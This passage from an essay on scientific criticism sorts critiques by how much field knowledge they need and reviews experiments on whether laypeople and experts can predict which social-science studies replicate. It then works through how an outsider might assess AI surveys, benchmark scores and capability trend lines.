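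Outside critics often have to know people who can do the science, but seldom have to be able to do it themselves. A critic who finds an impossible average needs neither interactional nor contributory expertise. A critic needs interactional expertise, or a colleague who has it, to judge whether it is suspicious that researchers dropped some patients. Contributory expertise is necessary mainly for producing new evidence, as the Kinsey committee would have had to do to replace Kinsey's figure with its own. Even a critic who rejects a conclusion outright can sometimes rely on other people's experiments, as the critics of the positivity ratio did.

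### Five kinds of criticism

The cases so far fall roughly into five kinds, which call for more knowledge of the subject as one goes down the table.

| Criticism | What the critic asks | What the critic has to know | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and internal consistency | Can all these numbers be true together? | What each number counts | The impossible averages in psychology papers |
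| Validity of a test | Does the test go wrong as rarely as the researchers claim, given how the data arose? | How the data arose, in full | The dead salmon's "active" voxels |
| Sampling and design | Could data gathered in this way answer the question? | Which differences between people or cases matter | Kinsey's volunteers |
| Choice of model or prior | Is this curve, or this starting assumption, reasonable here? | What is normal in the subject | The effect sizes that Bem's critics assumed |
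| Verdict on the world | Is the conclusion true? | The field's other evidence | Fisher's claim that the case against cigarettes was fallacious |

Critics who only rerun a paper's analysis need the least knowledge of the field, but they may still need the authors' help. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary of a large social science project, reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tried to repeat the original analysis of 143 papers and got precisely the same result for 54%. The rate was 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A different result from a rebuilt dataset may be due to the critic's mistake.

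Disagreements about models are harder to settle. In another part of the same project, at least five analysts independently tested the main claim of each of 100 papers, using the original data and whatever method they thought best. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, no clear result in 24% and the opposite conclusion in 2%. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original estimate. Critics who try another reasonable model will therefore often get a different number. To call the original wrong, they have to argue that the new model suits the subject better, and that takes the sort of facts Norton has in mind.

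Showing that an error matters can also take more knowledge of the field than showing that it exists. McIntyre and McKitrick could demonstrate the centring error in the "hockey stick" temperature reconstruction with random numbers. To find out how the error affected the reconstructed temperatures, people had to redo the reconstruction and ask what bristlecone pine rings record.

### Can laypeople tell which studies will hold up?

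Several experiments have tested how well people without training in a field can judge its findings. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The participants, some of them first-year psychology students, read a short, plain-language description of each study and guessed whether it had replicated.

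The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time about whether a study had replicated. The other 110 also learned how strong the original evidence was, from a Bayes factor and a phrase such as "moderate evidence", and were right 67% of the time. Fourteen of the 27 studies had replicated, so always answering yes would have been right 52% of the time.

People predicted replication much more accurately when they agreed with one another. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that nine of the ten studies people trusted most had replicated, and none of the four they trusted least. They were divided about the other 13, of which five had replicated. These ratings combine both groups, so nearly half the participants had seen the strength of the evidence. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*,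 Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had social scientists bet on a different set of studies. Of the studies they ranked highest, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of those they ranked lowest.

Laypeople know something about psychology's subject because they have watched other people all their lives. That experience may be enough to make them doubt that looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* makes anyone less religious, an effect that failed to replicate. In Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou suggest that researchers treat strong public disbelief in an effect as a red flag and collect more evidence for it. This advice would be less useful in genetics, since nobody has everyday experience of gene activity.

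The plain descriptions probably helped a lot too. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) gave 405 online workers extracts from 89 psychology papers in the original wording. The workers read carefully, and 92% of their responses gave the correct number of participants in the study. Yet their average forecast was above 50% for all 89 papers, only 36 of which had replicated, and their forecasts were no higher for the papers that had replicated. However, Wang and colleagues had left out the results sections, so the workers saw none of the statistics that a methodologist would look at first.

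*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) comes closest to testing methodologists. It compared 98 people experienced in judging social research with 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates. The experienced group averaged eight publications and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research methods, while the beginners had almost no publications and scored 6.6. Neither group specialised in the topics, which ranged from humour during the Italian lockdown to deaths among older Mexicans.

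The participants discussed each claim in groups and then made final forecasts, which the researchers checked against 29 replications. The experienced participants were right 61% of the time and the beginners 69%. Quiz scores were unrelated to accuracy. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always answering yes would have scored 66%. With so few claims, the beginners' lead may well be luck, but the results show no sign that training in method helped anyone predict the outcome.

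Other forecasters have done better. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts in the large social science project correctly predicted the results of about three-quarters of 132 replications, when only about half of the project's papers replicated. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 73% accuracy for a betting market and 68% for group discussion, though based on only 37 replications.

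In all of these experiments, participants made something close to a judgment about what is true of the world, where knowledge of method alone should help least. None tested whether trained people find more of the errors in a paper, which is mostly what methodologists offer to do.

### An outsider looks at AI research

Suppose an organisation invites 5,000 AI researchers to take a survey. Of the 400 who reply, 240 expect AI to do most office work by 2035. A critic who has never studied machine learning can see that the 60% figure comes from only 8% of the people invited. The true share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of the others agree, to 96.8%, if all of them do. The critic can also look for ambiguous questions, and for answers that contradict each other, as the forecasts for tasks and occupations did in Grace's surveys.

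Nobody believes either extreme, but to narrow the range the critic has to assume something about researchers who ignore surveys. If between 40% and 60% of them agree, the true share is between 42% and 60%. The critic should judge that assumption by asking the organisers how the people who replied compare with those who didn't. Somebody in the field could say whether a list drawn from published papers would miss people at companies that no longer publish much, and what researchers would take "most office work" to mean. The critic can't tell whether the 240 are right, and couldn't even with a degree in machine learning, since the answer depends partly on employers and the law.

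Suppose a developer announces that its new model answered 184 of 200 chemistry questions correctly, while the old one answered 176. A critic can calculate that the 95% confidence interval for the four-point gain runs from about −2 to 10 points if the two scores are separate samples. Question-by-question results could narrow that interval, so the critic has good reason to ask for them.

An outsider is less likely to think to ask how the developer ran the test. A developer can let a model try each question many times and submit its most common answer, or let it search the web, which makes the score incomparable with one from a single unaided attempt. People who run such tests would ask about this straight away, and about whether the questions had appeared in the training data. One conversation with them will supply most of the right questions, though it won't give the critic interactional expertise.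 Other gaps need a different expert. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect chemist would score only 95%, and it takes a chemist to notice the errors. To find out whether the model would be useful in a laboratory, somebody has to try it in one, because even careful analysis of the 200 answers can't show this.

Trend lines are probably the most tempting target for an outsider, because they look like pure mathematics. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every six months for four years, and a forecaster extends the trend for another three years. That adds six doublings, which would multiply the measure by 64. If the data also allow a doubling time as short as five months or as long as eight, the critic can calculate that the factor could be anything from 23 to 147. The critic can also easily check whether the forecaster plotted every model or only the record-holders, and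 whether an S-shaped curve fits equally well.

Choosing what to plot the measure against is harder. Suppose the computing power that developers used for their best models quadrupled every six months over the same four years. The data would fit two rules equally well: ability doubles every six months, or ability doubles whenever computing power quadruples. If computing power starts to quadruple only once a year, the first rule still predicts a 64-fold increase in ability over three years, but the second predicts an eightfold increase. No statistical test of the existing data can separate the two rules, because their predictions for those four years are identical. The critic would have to learn what developers changed from one model to the next and ask whether they can keep doing it.

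Even specialists can't know whether the trend will continue, so an outsider is at less of a disadvantage here than with the benchmark. But a critic who says that growth will stop next year is making a claim about AI, and needs to know as much about AI as someone who says that growth will continue. Exponential growth must end eventually, but we can't work out when from that fact alone.
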